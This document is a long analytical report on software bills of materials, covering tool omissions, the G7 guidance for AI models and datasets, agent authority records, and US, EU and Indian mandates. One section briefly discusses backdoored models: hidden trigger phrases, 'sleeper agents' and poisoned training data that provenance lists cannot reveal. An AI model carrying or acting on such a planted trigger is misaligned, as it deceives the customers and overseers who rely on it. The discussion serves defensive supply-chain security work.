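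Other omissions are deliberate. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) reports that cdxgen has a built-in list of Python packages it leaves out, including pip. Microsoft's tool did not count the Rust language as a component, while the other tools in the comparison did. Someone reading the SBOM cannot tell whether such a component is missing from the software or only from the SBOM. Common SBOM tools also overlook many programs that people install by hand in container images, according to research cited in *Software Dark Matter* (2026).

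These findings are hard to reconcile with CISA's test for coverage, under which a recipient should be able to take a component's absence from an SBOM as a sign that the product doesn't contain it. At present that is reasonable only if the recipient knows how the author made the SBOM. Finding a package in an SBOM is good evidence that the product contains it, or at least that its developers asked for it, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that the product doesn't.

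### Who checks the list

The new fields should help recipients judge an SBOM's quality, but tools have been slow to fill them in. In tests by Prado and colleagues, only cdxgen provided hashes or a generation context. None of the three tools named the supplier of any package, although the US government had listed that field as a minimum element since 2021. The tested versions predate the final guidance, so newer ones may do better. Filled fields can also be wrong. In a study by Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's tool named a supplier for 62% of Python packages, but in the projects they checked by hand, the named supplier was correct only about 10% of the time.

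CISA recognises that recipients may want to check that an SBOM is accurate and complete, but says such checks are "out of the scope of the SBOM Minimum Elements". It suggests using source code repositories or tools that analyse finished programs to look for components missing from the list. In the same document, CISA says SBOM data has improved so much since 2021 that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". The measurements from 2025 and 2026 do not support that expectation, except perhaps for projects with a good lock file and a tool that reads it properly.

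CISA has known about the disagreement between tools since at least November 2024, when it began a project with Carnegie Mellon University to study why SBOMs differ (Livesay, 2024, *CISA, Carnegie Mellon launch SBOM harmonization project comparing transparency processes*). CISA could reasonably leave detailed testing to others, because the right method depends on the programming language and the tool. But a supplier can currently fill in all 17 fields, sign the file and still leave out the package that a customer most needs to find.

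Before relying on an SBOM tool, companies can test it with a small sample product that brings in a known package through two or three others. The check is simply to make an SBOM for the product and search it for that package. Prado and colleagues plan to turn the failures they found into a public set of tests, which companies could use to check for many more kinds of omission each time they update the tool.

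## Extending the list to models and datasets

A shop that buys an AI assistant could receive a perfect SBOM of the assistant's software packages and still not know which model generates the answers, who trained it or on what data. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries proposed a longer list that includes this information. They call it an SBOM for AI, while many researchers and companies call it an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM.

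### The G7 guidance

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on 12 May. Italy's ACN and Germany's BSI led the work, and the European Commission and the national agencies of the United States, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom took part. The guidance adds detail to an outline from a year earlier, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis says in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that it could help companies meet some obligations under the EU's AI Act.

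An AI system is still software, so the new elements come on top of an ordinary SBOM. The G7 list has 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Purpose | Some of its elements |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10 elements) | Describes the list itself | Author, timestamp, tool name |
| System (9) | Describes the AI system as a whole | Components, data flow between them, intended application area |
| Models (13) | Identifies each model and explains how its producer made it | Identifier, hash, training properties |
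| Datasets (10) | Identifies the data and its origin | Provenance, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure (2) | Covers what the system needs in order to run | Software dependencies, link to a list of hardware |
| Security properties (4) | Describes protective measures | Security controls, certifications, link to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Measures security and day-to-day operation | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

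All ten metadata elements are also in CISA's general SBOM guidance, so the new material is in the other six clusters. Some of the new elements, such as a model's version or a file's hash, are precise. But "security controls" could mean encryption, output filters or rules for staff, so two honest suppliers could write entries that no program can compare.

The clusters also overlap. A supplier could reasonably put LiteLLM under the system's components or under infrastructure software, because the guidance mentions software dependencies in both places. After an attack, a customer looking for a package should therefore search the whole file, not just one cluster.

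### A worked example

In this invented example, a company sells Returns Desk, an assistant that answers shoppers' questions about orders and refunds. The company fine-tuned (further trained) an open model, Heron 8B, on 40,000 old support conversations. LiteLLM, the model gateway, sends routine questions to the fine-tuned model and difficult ones to Osprey, a larger model that another company runs on its own servers.

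Part of the SBOM for AI might look like this:

| Cluster | Element | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Timestamp | 2 November 2026, 09:14 UTC | Tool |
| System | Components | Two models, LiteLLM, order database | Tool, with a check by the supplier |
| System | Data flow | Shopper → LiteLLM → Heron or Osprey → shopper | Supplier |
| Models | Name and hash | heron-returns 3, SHA-256 `7b1e…` | Tool |
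| Models | Description (lineage) | Fine-tuned from Heron 8B | Supplier |
| Models | Training properties of Heron 8B | Link to the producer's documentation | Heron's producer |
| Models | Hash of Osprey | Unknown | Often unknown, because the supplier never receives the file |
| Datasets | Name and hash of the fine-tuning data | support-chats-2025, SHA-256 `c40d…` | Tool |
| Datasets | Sensitivity of the fine-tuning data | Contains customers' names and addresses | Supplier |
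| Datasets | Provenance of Heron's original training data | "Public web pages"; details unknown | Heron's producer, but often unknown |
| Infrastructure | Software | LiteLLM, with its exact version and hash | Tool |
| Security | Vulnerability referencing | Link to Heron's security page | Heron's producer |
| Performance | Security metrics for Osprey | Unknown | Osprey's producer, but often unknown |

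A tool can fill in whatever it can read or calculate from the files. The supplier can describe its own data and how the parts fit together, but it depends on what other companies choose to publish about the training of Heron or Osprey.

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that many of the largest commercial producers treat training data as a trade secret, so the most widely used models may have the emptiest entries. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and record each gap as a "known unknown", much as CISA advises for ordinary SBOMs. The G7 guidance tells SBOM authors to do this for missing versions and model hashes, but gives no such instruction for dataset provenance.

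### Is the model safe to use?

A customer worried about a malicious model needs to know whether the file is the one the producer released, whether loading it runs harmful code, and whether someone trained the model to misbehave. An SBOM for AI helps a good deal with confirming the file's identity, less with detecting harmful code, and hardly at all with detecting malicious training.

The customer can check the file's identity by comparing its hash with the one the producer published. This works as long as an attacker who replaced the file could not also replace the published hash. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in the model, so the hash of heron-returns will never match that of Heron 8B. The makers of Returns Desk therefore have to check the original before they start training, and should record its hash too.

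The G7 guidance also does not specify which files to hash. Its examples are the weights (the model's numbers), the model file or "other model related artifacts". A hash of the weights alone would not reveal changes to the Python code that comes with them.

A matching hash does not make a file safe to load, since the producer may have released a malicious file. To load it safely, the customer needs a scan or a safe format such as safetensors. The 13 model elements do not include the file format, although a supplier could mention it among the security controls. Adding it would be useful, because a tool can identify the format without anyone's input.

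Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built both checks into a framework called AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), described in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025). AIRS has 41 fields, including a hash for each weights file, each settings file and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. Other fields record which file formats the loading program accepts and what it blocked.

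The researchers tested AIRS on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The loading program accepted a genuine safetensors file, blocked an unsafe file in a pickle-based format and rejected a safetensors file in which the researchers had changed a single byte. Any working hash check combined with a list of approved formats should do the same. The test is useful because it shows that a program can run the checks and save signed evidence of the outcome, which a customer could inspect instead of relying on the supplier's word.

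No element in the G7 list shows whether someone trained the model to misbehave. The producer supplies the entries on training and data, and would leave out a hidden trigger phrase it had planted and may not know about one planted by someone else. *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, warned that poisoned web-scale datasets and "sleeper agents" inside language models could be difficult or impossible to detect.

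Nathanson and colleagues also looked for signs that a model's training data included particular material, which is known as contamination. A model tends to give text it has trained on a higher probability than new text, so their probe compared these probabilities. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.65 on contaminated material and 0.51 in a control run. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught half of the contaminated cases.

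That result is weak, and the control run suggests it is also unreliable. When there is nothing to detect, a probe should flag about 5% of cases at that threshold, but it flagged 27%. The pilot's sample size was only 30, so chance could easily explain the gap. The researchers recommend using the probes to decide what to examine more closely, not to approve a model.

The dataset entries are more useful once somebody has found a problem. After researchers found illegal images in LAION-5B, nobody could automatically trace the models trained on it. If those models had come with lists of their datasets, a company could have searched the lists for LAION-5B the way it searches an ordinary SBOM for a malicious package. It would also have needed the lineage of each fine-tuned model, because the dataset might be listed only for the original model.

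### Building an open standard

Programs can search these lists only if suppliers write them in a common format. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of volunteers extended the SBOM format SPDX to models and datasets. The group began in 2021 and held weekly meetings open to anyone. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part, but only 20 had attended more than six meetings.

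The volunteers considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, of which they made 11 compulsory. Early drafts that tried to record everything met resistance, because most organisations do not keep such detailed records. The final version has, for example, one field for biases that somebody has already documented, rather than a request for every possible bias in a model.

The group tested the result in four ways:

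- They compared it with several sets of rules. It had a place for 13 of the 14 kinds of information they drew from the EU AI Act. The missing one was who took part in testing.
- They extracted 46 requirements from eight studies of how organisations would use such a list, and found a field for each.
- They asked ten practitioners what they needed to know about an AI system, without showing them the proposed fields. The format covered everything except configuration and deployment.
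- A multinational software company compared the fields with its own ethics and legal checklists, and the format covered all of them. Automated tools could fill in 40% of the fields for models from other producers.

Most of these tests show that the format has room for the information, but not that a supplier can get it. Members of the project also did much of the matching themselves. Two working groups reviewed part of it and agreed with the method, but said a line-by-line check would take longer. The 40% figure is the most informative for a supplier, even though it comes from a single company, because someone has to find the other 60% by hand or leave it blank.

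Before they built AIRS, Nathanson and colleagues designed their own list with ten categories of information and tried to complete it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models and for the models on their laboratory's internal platform. Many questions required facts that the producer had not published or that nobody outside could verify. They concluded that people could not keep filling in such lists by hand at scale, and that a complete list would not necessarily help anyone understand the risks. They also recommended that each entry give its source and its author's level of confidence, a practice that would suit any format.

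### How complete the lists are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) produced lists for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used OWASP's free generator, which reads a model's public page and files. The generator also scores each list's completeness out of 100, and the average was 54 and the highest 69.

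| Information | Share of lists that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The scores are somewhat generous. Every list received the full 20 points for basic file structure, which gives a customer no information about the model. Nearly every list also had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

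The zeros, however, probably reflect the generator's limits more than gaps in what publishers wrote. The generator may have failed to recognise what a model was for or to put that information in the right field. The publishers of nearly 98,000 models are unlikely to have all left it out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may have affected the results.

Some of the gaps exist because publishers never documented the information, and better tools would not fix those. Of the models whose lists linked to a research paper, 65% also had a dataset listed, compared with 35% of the rest.

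The fields in the study do not include a hash, so the study does not show how often customers could check a model file. That frequency would be more useful than the average score for finding malicious files.

### What practitioners think

Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the security company Cybeats, called the G7 guidance "amazing" and said it covered 80 to 90% of what people need, according to CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. He thought it dealt poorly with what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein, the head of Manifest Cyber, also welcomed it but worried about how easily organisations could put it into practice. Both men have built tools that generate these lists and so have an interest in the idea succeeding, which makes their criticisms more persuasive than their praise.

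Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025 and co-wrote the memo on AI transparency, thinks the document is useful but misnamed. "These aren't the minimum elements," he told CyberScoop, because nobody has to provide them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that he also considers many of the clusters hard to measure, or even to define in a way that works across organisations.

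Raidman and Friedman may both be right, since a list can cover nearly everything a customer wants to know and still be too long for most suppliers to complete. Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting the discussion from 21 fields about models and datasets, plus a full SBOM. Even some of those fields are hard to fill in. For example, a dataset assembled from websites around the world has no obvious country of origin.

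The core list can be short if it is meant for dealing with attacks, because the name, version, hash, supplier and lineage of each model and dataset are enough to find a known malicious one. A customer choosing between products may reasonably ask for much more, but suppliers don't all need to answer in the same form.

Even a short list will be harder to keep current than one for ordinary software. The producer of Osprey could change the model, and Returns Desk would use the new version without the makers of Returns Desk building or releasing anything. If the assistant also looks up refund rules in a shared folder, the folder's hash changes whenever someone edits a document. Friedman and Leiserson recognise this difficulty with collections of documents and would accept ways other than a hash to identify a particular version.

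Customers will have trouble noticing when a list is out of date. CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) notes that a security team still has to check whether the list matches the system in use. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the magazine that the minimum elements create visibility but "do not create assurance". He would also ask suppliers of higher-risk systems for test results and records of data flows.

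### Agents that choose their own tools

Returns Desk only answers questions. If its makers turned it into an agent that could issue refunds, search the web and pick further tools as it worked, its risks would depend on what it could do as well as what it contained.

The G7 agencies considered adding an element for a system's autonomy, which would have helped customers judge how much damage a compromised system could do. They decided against a separate element, partly because different countries may handle autonomy through other rules, such as those on safety. The SPDX volunteers have also left agents until version 3.1, and AIRS does not cover agents.

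Friedman and Leiserson explain why agents are hard to capture in a list of components. An agent may start up for one task, use outside services with someone else's authority and disappear when it finishes. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for models to reach outside programs and data. A list can show an agent's components, but not what the agent is doing at a given moment.

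Existing tools also miss much of what an agent's makers did decide in advance. *AgentFlow* (2026) compared several and found that they mostly list models and packages without recording which agent uses which model, prompt or tool. Its method maps those links by analysing the agent program's code. A company could use this map to find every agent that can call a compromised tool, but the map would probably omit tools that an agent discovers only while running. The company would need logs of the agent's calls to find those.

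*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes recording an agent's authority in a separate file that refers to the SBOM and the SBOM for AI. The file lists the agent's tools and credentials, the data it can reach, and the actions that need approval. Before a release, a team could compare the files for the old and new versions and see, for example, that the agent can now issue refunds without approval.

Such a file could have helped at LiteLLM, where the October attacker got in through an experimental agent service. A record of what the service could access would have shown a reviewer the GitHub owner's token, which an ordinary SBOM would have left out because it lists only packages.

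## Should software bills of materials be compulsory?

CISA's guidance on SBOMs and the G7's list for AI are voluntary, so suppliers can usually refuse to reveal what is in their products. The European Union will make SBOMs compulsory for most connected products from December 2027. The United States has never had a general SBOM rule. Until January 2026, it required suppliers to declare that they developed software securely, which people often confuse with an SBOM rule.

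### From an executive order to each agency's choice

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, a few months after investigators discovered malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used. The order, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2021), directed NIST to write guidance on ten subjects. One was giving buyers an SBOM for each product, directly or on a public website. Another was attesting, or formally declaring, that a company follows secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, would then make agencies follow the guidance. The last step was to write the requirements into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government contracts, and to drop products that did not comply.

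In February 2022, NIST published its *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e*. That September, OMB made one part compulsory through memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to obtain an attestation from the producer before using new software or a major new version. Agencies had 270 days to start doing this for critical software and 365 days for the rest, according to Crowell & Moring's *Going Hard on Software*. Mayer Brown's *OMB Announces Requirements for Ensuring the Integrity of Software* (2022) notes that agencies could also demand an outside assessment of especially critical products and ask OMB for extensions and waivers.

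Software bills of materials (SBOMs) stayed optional in US government procurement. An agency could ask for one in a tender, depending on how critical the software was, as Thompson Hine's *U.S. Government Issues Software Security Procurement Guidance* (2022) explains. The agency then had to keep the SBOM unless the producer posted it online, according to Covington's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Self-Attestations by Software Developers* (2022).

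| Date | Document | Attestation | SBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Executive Order 14028 | A subject for NIST's guidance | A subject for NIST's guidance |
| September 2022 | M-22-18 | Compulsory before an agency used the software | Only if the agency asked |
| January 2026 | M-26-05 | Only if the agency asks | Only if the agency asks |

An attestation describes how a company works, while an SBOM lists what is in its product. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal officials at a 2025 meeting pointed out that a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food. A company could have followed every practice on the form and still shipped a product containing LiteLLM 1.82.8, and its attestation would not have helped a customer find the package.

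OMB's director cancelled M-22-18 and a companion memorandum on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05), Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and each must set its own rules for checking suppliers. They may write contracts that require a current SBOM on request.

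For cloud services, Vought advises agencies to ask for an SBOM of the software running in production. Such a list would have revealed the appointment system that the analyst missed in the hypothetical search for LiteLLM.

The memorandum changed very little for SBOMs. A subheading in GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Memo Rescinds Mandatory Software Security Vetting* describes SBOMs as previously mandatory, and Hamer and colleagues write that the 2021 order obliged every federal supplier to issue one. The order's text does not impose that requirement, and the officials at Hamer and colleagues' meeting agreed that the SBOM language was voluntary. The mistake matters because critics cite M-22-18 as proof that compulsory SBOMs fail, but the government tried compulsory attestations, not compulsory SBOMs.

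The end of the attestations may matter more for malicious code. The practices listed in the 2021 order included keeping build environments separate and using as few outside products as possible in them. LiteLLM had no such separation in March 2026, when its scanner could read its publishing key. But a supplier's signed promise to separate environments did not guarantee that it would. The rule also covered only software developed after 14 September 2022 and major updates to older products, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports a participant's claim that some suppliers avoided the rule by not raising a product's version number.

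In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14144 called for replacing these promises with machine-readable attestations that tracked where software came from, so that computers could check them. President Trump dropped that plan a few months later in Executive Order 14306. Officials told Hamer and colleagues that nobody had thought it through. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the administration also abandoned the last step of the 2021 order, which was to put the attestation form into the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

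### What the European Union will require

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to connected hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. From 11 December 2027, the manufacturer must draw up a software bill of materials for each product in a common machine-readable format. Products already on sale by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Regulators can fine a manufacturer that breaks the rule up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

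The Act does not cover every AI assistant. If the makers of Returns Desk sold it as a program that shops install, they would need an SBOM for the program and for any server they had designed for it to depend on. If shops used Returns Desk only through a website, it would probably count as a cloud service, which the EU regulates mainly through a separate law on network security.

A serious weakness is that the SBOM has to list only direct dependencies ("at the very least the top-level dependencies"). For Ward Helper, the imaginary hospital assistant, a list that included CrewAI but not LiteLLM would meet this minimum, and searching it for the malicious version of LiteLLM would find nothing. In the AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus mapped, such a list could leave out most of the packages.

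Since July 2026, voluntary US guidance has recommended that software bills of materials list every component, so the EU will start by enforcing a less complete list than the United States already recommends.

Many manufacturers will need a deeper list anyway. The Act requires them to deal with vulnerabilities in all of a product's components for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years, and they can hardly do that for packages they don't know about. The European Commission may also specify the SBOM's format and contents in more detail. In the meantime, manufacturers can use *Technical Guideline TR-03183* (2024), which the German agency BSI wrote to show them what sort of requirements to expect.

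Manufacturers do not have to publish their SBOMs or show them to customers. If they choose to share one with users, they only have to say where to find it. A national regulator can demand an SBOM with a reasoned request when it needs one to check compliance. Regulators may also collect SBOMs for a whole category of product to measure how heavily Europe depends on particular components. They can give their joint EU group only anonymised totals, but these could still show that hundreds of products rely on one volunteer's library. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, could use such a finding to decide which maintainers to pay.

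The Act exempts free software from the SBOM duty if its producers do not make money from it. Foundations and other organisations that count as open-source stewards need a security policy but no SBOM, and they cannot be fined. A company that builds a free package into its own product must check the package and, if it is a direct dependency, list it in the product's SBOM. This puts the work on the business that earns money from the code, which addresses much of what Markus Unterwaditzer and Armin Ronacher complained about when PyPI imposed its login rule.

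The boundary is harder to draw for companies that give away a package and sell support or an extended version. In July 2026 the European Commission announced non-binding advice on this and other questions, with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). ENISA followed in October with technical advice on SBOMs for small companies and stewards.

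### Medical devices and Indian finance

The United States requires SBOMs for one kind of product, internet-capable medical devices. Under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, a manufacturer seeking permission to sell such a device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM covering the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. The FDA has been prepared to turn away incomplete applications since October 2023.

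The SBOM requirement for medical devices is easy to enforce, because a manufacturer without an SBOM cannot sell the device. But it works only because the FDA already reviews such devices before they go on sale, and no agency does that for ordinary software. The law requires manufacturers to give the SBOM to the FDA but not to hospitals, although the FDA recommends sharing it with users too.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, put the duty on buyers. Its 2024 cybersecurity framework requires stock exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms to obtain SBOMs for the software behind their critical systems, including transitive dependencies. If a supplier cannot provide one for an old or proprietary system, the firm's board has to approve an exception and explain how it will manage the risk. A broker can therefore point a reluctant supplier to a regulatory requirement, which American officials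 cannot do.

| Rule | Who must act | Minimum depth | Who sees the SBOM | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing since January 2026 | The supplier, if its contract says so | Set by the contract | The agency | A contract dispute |
| US medical devices | The manufacturer | Commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | The FDA | No permission to sell |
| EU products from December 2027 | The manufacturer | Top-level dependencies | Regulators, on request | A fine |
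| Indian securities firms | The firm that buys the software | All dependencies | The firm | The board must approve an exception |

### The case for a mandate

Much of the evidence about how suppliers and buyers behave comes from two closed meetings that university researchers in the Secure Software Supply Chain Center organised in 2025. Eighteen people from 17 companies attended the first, in March, and 12 people from six US agencies attended the second, in July. Participants voted on the topics in advance. The researchers wrote up the discussion from their notes and let participants review the draft. The meetings' rules forbid revealing who attended or who said what.

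Anonymity probably made people more candid, but it also means that nobody can check a story or ask the supplier for its side. Most points come from "a participant", with no count of how many others agreed. The organisers also chose people from organisations that already cared about software security. The two reports are good evidence that a problem exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

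Supporters of a mandate argue that suppliers have little reason to disclose what they use. Officials at the July meeting described suppliers who said they could not produce an SBOM, sent a partial one, or admitted to using open-source software without saying which. The suppliers argued that no agency could force them to provide a full list without a direct government requirement. Some officials had resorted to asking for the source code and making an SBOM themselves.

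Opponents can reply that buyers who want an SBOM should require it in the contract, as Vought suggests. One official had got results by using their agency's size as leverage. But smaller agencies lack that power, and sometimes no other supplier sells what they need. Officials also thought that suing suppliers over a contract would waste taxpayers' money, and worried that demanding more than the rules required could get the government sued. A hospital or small business buying an AI assistant has even less bargaining power.

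A second argument is that buyers lack the information to choose products with adequate security. The EU's lawmakers gave this as a reason for the Cyber Resilience Act. One American official expected SBOMs to embarrass companies into updating badly outdated components.

Neither hope fits the EU's rule very well, because customers do not have to receive the list. Even when suppliers share their SBOMs, the lists are an unreliable way to compare products. Wang and colleagues found that SBOM tools often produce different lists for the same software, so a product may appear to have few known flaws because its supplier's tool missed half the packages. A buyer could end up rewarding the supplier with the least complete SBOM. Some participants at the industry meeting thought that a supplier's willingness to provide an SBOM was a good sign, but it would no longer distinguish suppliers if a mandate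 required all of them to provide one.

The third argument is that common rules make it worthwhile to build good tools. Officials recalled that there were no SBOM tools in 2021 and said that by 2025 the tools were close to producing good results, with some effort from the user. But Wang and colleagues found that agreement between tools did not improve over a year. A law that requires SBOMs creates demand for tools that produce them, but it creates demand for accurate tools only if somebody checks the files and rejects bad ones.

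In CISA's *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025), agencies from 15 countries jointly argue that SBOMs help organisations respond faster to new vulnerabilities. This supports the use of SBOMs but not necessarily a legal duty to make them. The United States signed the document a few months before letting each of its agencies decide whether to require SBOMs.

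### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that paperwork takes time away from security. Besides Vought, several people in the industry raised this objection when OMB withdrew M-22-18, and *Manufacturing.net* collected some of their comments in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*. David Brumley of Bugcrowd said the old policy had become "compliance-by-paperwork", and Randolph Barr of Cequence Security thought this criticism largely fair. Jean-Paul Beregeaux of GuidePoint Security told GovCIO Media & Research that some suppliers had stopped selling to the government to avoid the cost.

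Tim Mackey of Black Duck replied that companies had known about the required practices for years, and that any burden reflected how much they needed to improve. He also pointed out that Vought called the practices unproven and then recommended the same NIST framework to agencies. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Bugcrowd offers the kind of testing Brumley recommends, in which products are attacked to find flaws, and Black Duck makes tools for tracking open-source components.

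Most of these complaints are about attestations, which require people to collect documents and a chief executive to sign a form. Once a company has set up its build pipeline, a tool can make an SBOM for each release with little extra work. The complaint is much stronger for old software. A participant from a large company told Lin and colleagues that it had dozens of products, many acquired with other companies and some more than twelve years old. Another had tried to document a build pipeline that had been running for over 30 years, but the only tool that supported its software failed because the company had customised it too heavily. The EU spares companies much of this work by exempting older products until somebody substantially modifies them.

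Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust called M-22-18 a "knee-jerk reaction" that did more harm than good, but he also blames insecure software on the lack of verifiable attestations and enforceable liability. He objects to rules that nobody can check. An SBOM is easier to check than an attestation, because a customer or regulator with the finished program can look for packages missing from the list. Companies can still fill one in carelessly. Participants at the industry meeting said that some companies "greenwash" their SBOMs to make a product look free of problems and do not want to answer questions about them.

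Critics also doubt that recipients use SBOMs. One industry participant had received few requests for them from customers. This is consistent with the officials' complaint that suppliers refuse to provide them, because six agencies that care about security are a small and unusual group of customers. The same participant's company used SBOMs internally to keep track of its components. Internal use is where they help most after an attack, because a supplier can search its own SBOMs for a poisoned package even if no customer has ever opened them.

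A mandate could give customers files they cannot act on. Officials at the July meeting said an SBOM is only data until somebody combines it with other sources. They also said companies rarely publish VEX statements unless told to, partly because admitting to a flaw can create legal liability. Customers without those statements could still search for known malicious versions first and leave ordinary flaws until the supplier has checked them.

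Another worry is that SBOMs would help attackers choose targets. An attacker who wanted to reach a particular bank could read its suppliers' public SBOMs, pick the package with the most overworked maintainer and try to steal that person's account. Lin and colleagues report that companies used to raise this concern more often. One participant thought the concern no longer justified secrecy, because attackers can extract the same information from a finished program with tools that are fast and improving.

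That reply works for software that customers install, but less well for an online service, where an attacker never gets a copy of the program. The danger also comes mainly from publishing SBOMs, so it is a weak argument against giving them to regulators or to customers who agree to keep them confidential. Whoever stores thousands of these files will still have to protect them, and ENISA's October advice lists threats to SBOMs and measures against them.

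Rules that differ from place to place also add costs. One company at the industry meeting had complied with an early version of SLSA, the framework for build security, and had to change its work when the next version came out. Crowell & Moring warns that suppliers to the US government must now track requirements by agency, or even by contract. That problem arose because a common rule was withdrawn, so this objection applies at least as strongly to leaving SBOMs to individual buyers.

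A company can meet most of the technical requirements in different countries with one complete SBOM in CycloneDX or SPDX. The EU has also barred its 27 members from adding their own security requirements for selling products that the Act covers. Barr similarly thinks that in finance, companies that follow the EU's strict rules will find it easier to satisfy American agencies. But using a single file does not settle who may see it. A supplier that must give its full list to an Indian broker may worry about competitors, which it would not do if only a European regulator could ask for the list.

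LeMagIT's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports a newer objection from speakers at the Open Source Summit in Prague, who argued that the Act's SBOM checks were already obsolete because developers use so much generative AI. They are right that an SBOM of packages will not show the origin of code that a model has written directly into a product, but "obsolete" seems too strong. The coding assistants that Shan tested almost never checked a package's signature or origin before trying to install it, which makes a record of what they installed more important. An SBOM made after the build would provide that record for the finished product, but not for the developer's laptop.

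### Do mandates change anything?

The best sign that a mandate changes behaviour comes from an ENISA survey of organisations at the end of 2025, two years before the EU's rule applies. CADE's *ENISA report finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across Europe* reports that 78% of the organisations had started using SBOMs, and 79% expected to be ready by December 2027. It also reports that 44% were running a pilot or using SBOMs to a limited extent. If the 44% are part of the 78%, about a third of the organisations had gone further.

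Organisations that answer a survey about SBOMs are probably more interested in them than most, and those that expect to be ready may not be. Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries* reports that ENISA also found gaps in skills, data quality and completeness. Help Net Security's *Software supply chains are heading for a transparency test* reports that the organisations are preparing with new tools, automation and changes to how they develop software, so at least some of their effort goes beyond producing documents.

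American agencies will provide another test. Tim Amerson of GuidePoint Security expects them to keep asking for SBOMs for their most important systems and to rely on existing contracts and past performance for the rest. If he is right, withdrawing M-22-18 will do little harm. But some of the agencies that ask will get nothing useful if suppliers keep behaving as they did at the time of the July meeting.

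The main benefit of SBOMs should be helping organisations find a compromised package faster, but no published study seems to have compared how quickly they do this with and without SBOMs. Officials at the July meeting said that an SBOM let them examine only the components that had changed in a new version instead of analysing all the code again. That saves work on routine updates, but it is little evidence of how much SBOMs help in an emergency.

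A software bill of materials (SBOM) would probably bring some benefit in an emergency by helping a company find affected products quickly. After LiteLLM's October compromise, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload. A company that could find the affected products in minutes had time to cancel its keys, but questioning a dozen teams would probably have taken too long. The benefit would be smaller if the SBOM were incomplete or outdated.

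A government could cheaply test whether software bills of materials (SBOMs) speed up the response to malicious code. It could choose some agencies that have SBOMs from their suppliers and some that don't, give them all the name of a harmless package without warning, and time how long each takes to list every system that contains it. Officials could then check the lists against the systems themselves, which would also measure how many copies the SBOMs missed. Until somebody runs such a test, both the claim that SBOMs greatly speed up a response and the claim that they are mere paperwork rest mostly on experience and reasoning.

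### Four ways to design the rule

People who argue about compulsory SBOMs often have different rules in mind. The table compares four possible rules for commercial software. Nobody has published comparable costs for them, so the entries are judgements.

| Design | Cost to suppliers | Enforceability | Value after a malicious release |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request, through contracts | Low for each file, but each buyer may want different terms | Weak, except for large buyers | Low if the buyer first asks during an attack; good if it already has a current file |
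| Held for regulators | Low, since few people will ask for the file | Strong penalties, but only if regulators inspect | Moderate, because the supplier can search its own lists and warn customers |
| Shared with customers | Higher, because of secure delivery, frequent updates and questions | Good, because customers will notice a missing file | High, because customers can search all their products at once |
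| Public | Low to deliver, with more risk of exposure | Very good, because anyone can check | High, because researchers can help to find affected products, but attackers can search too |

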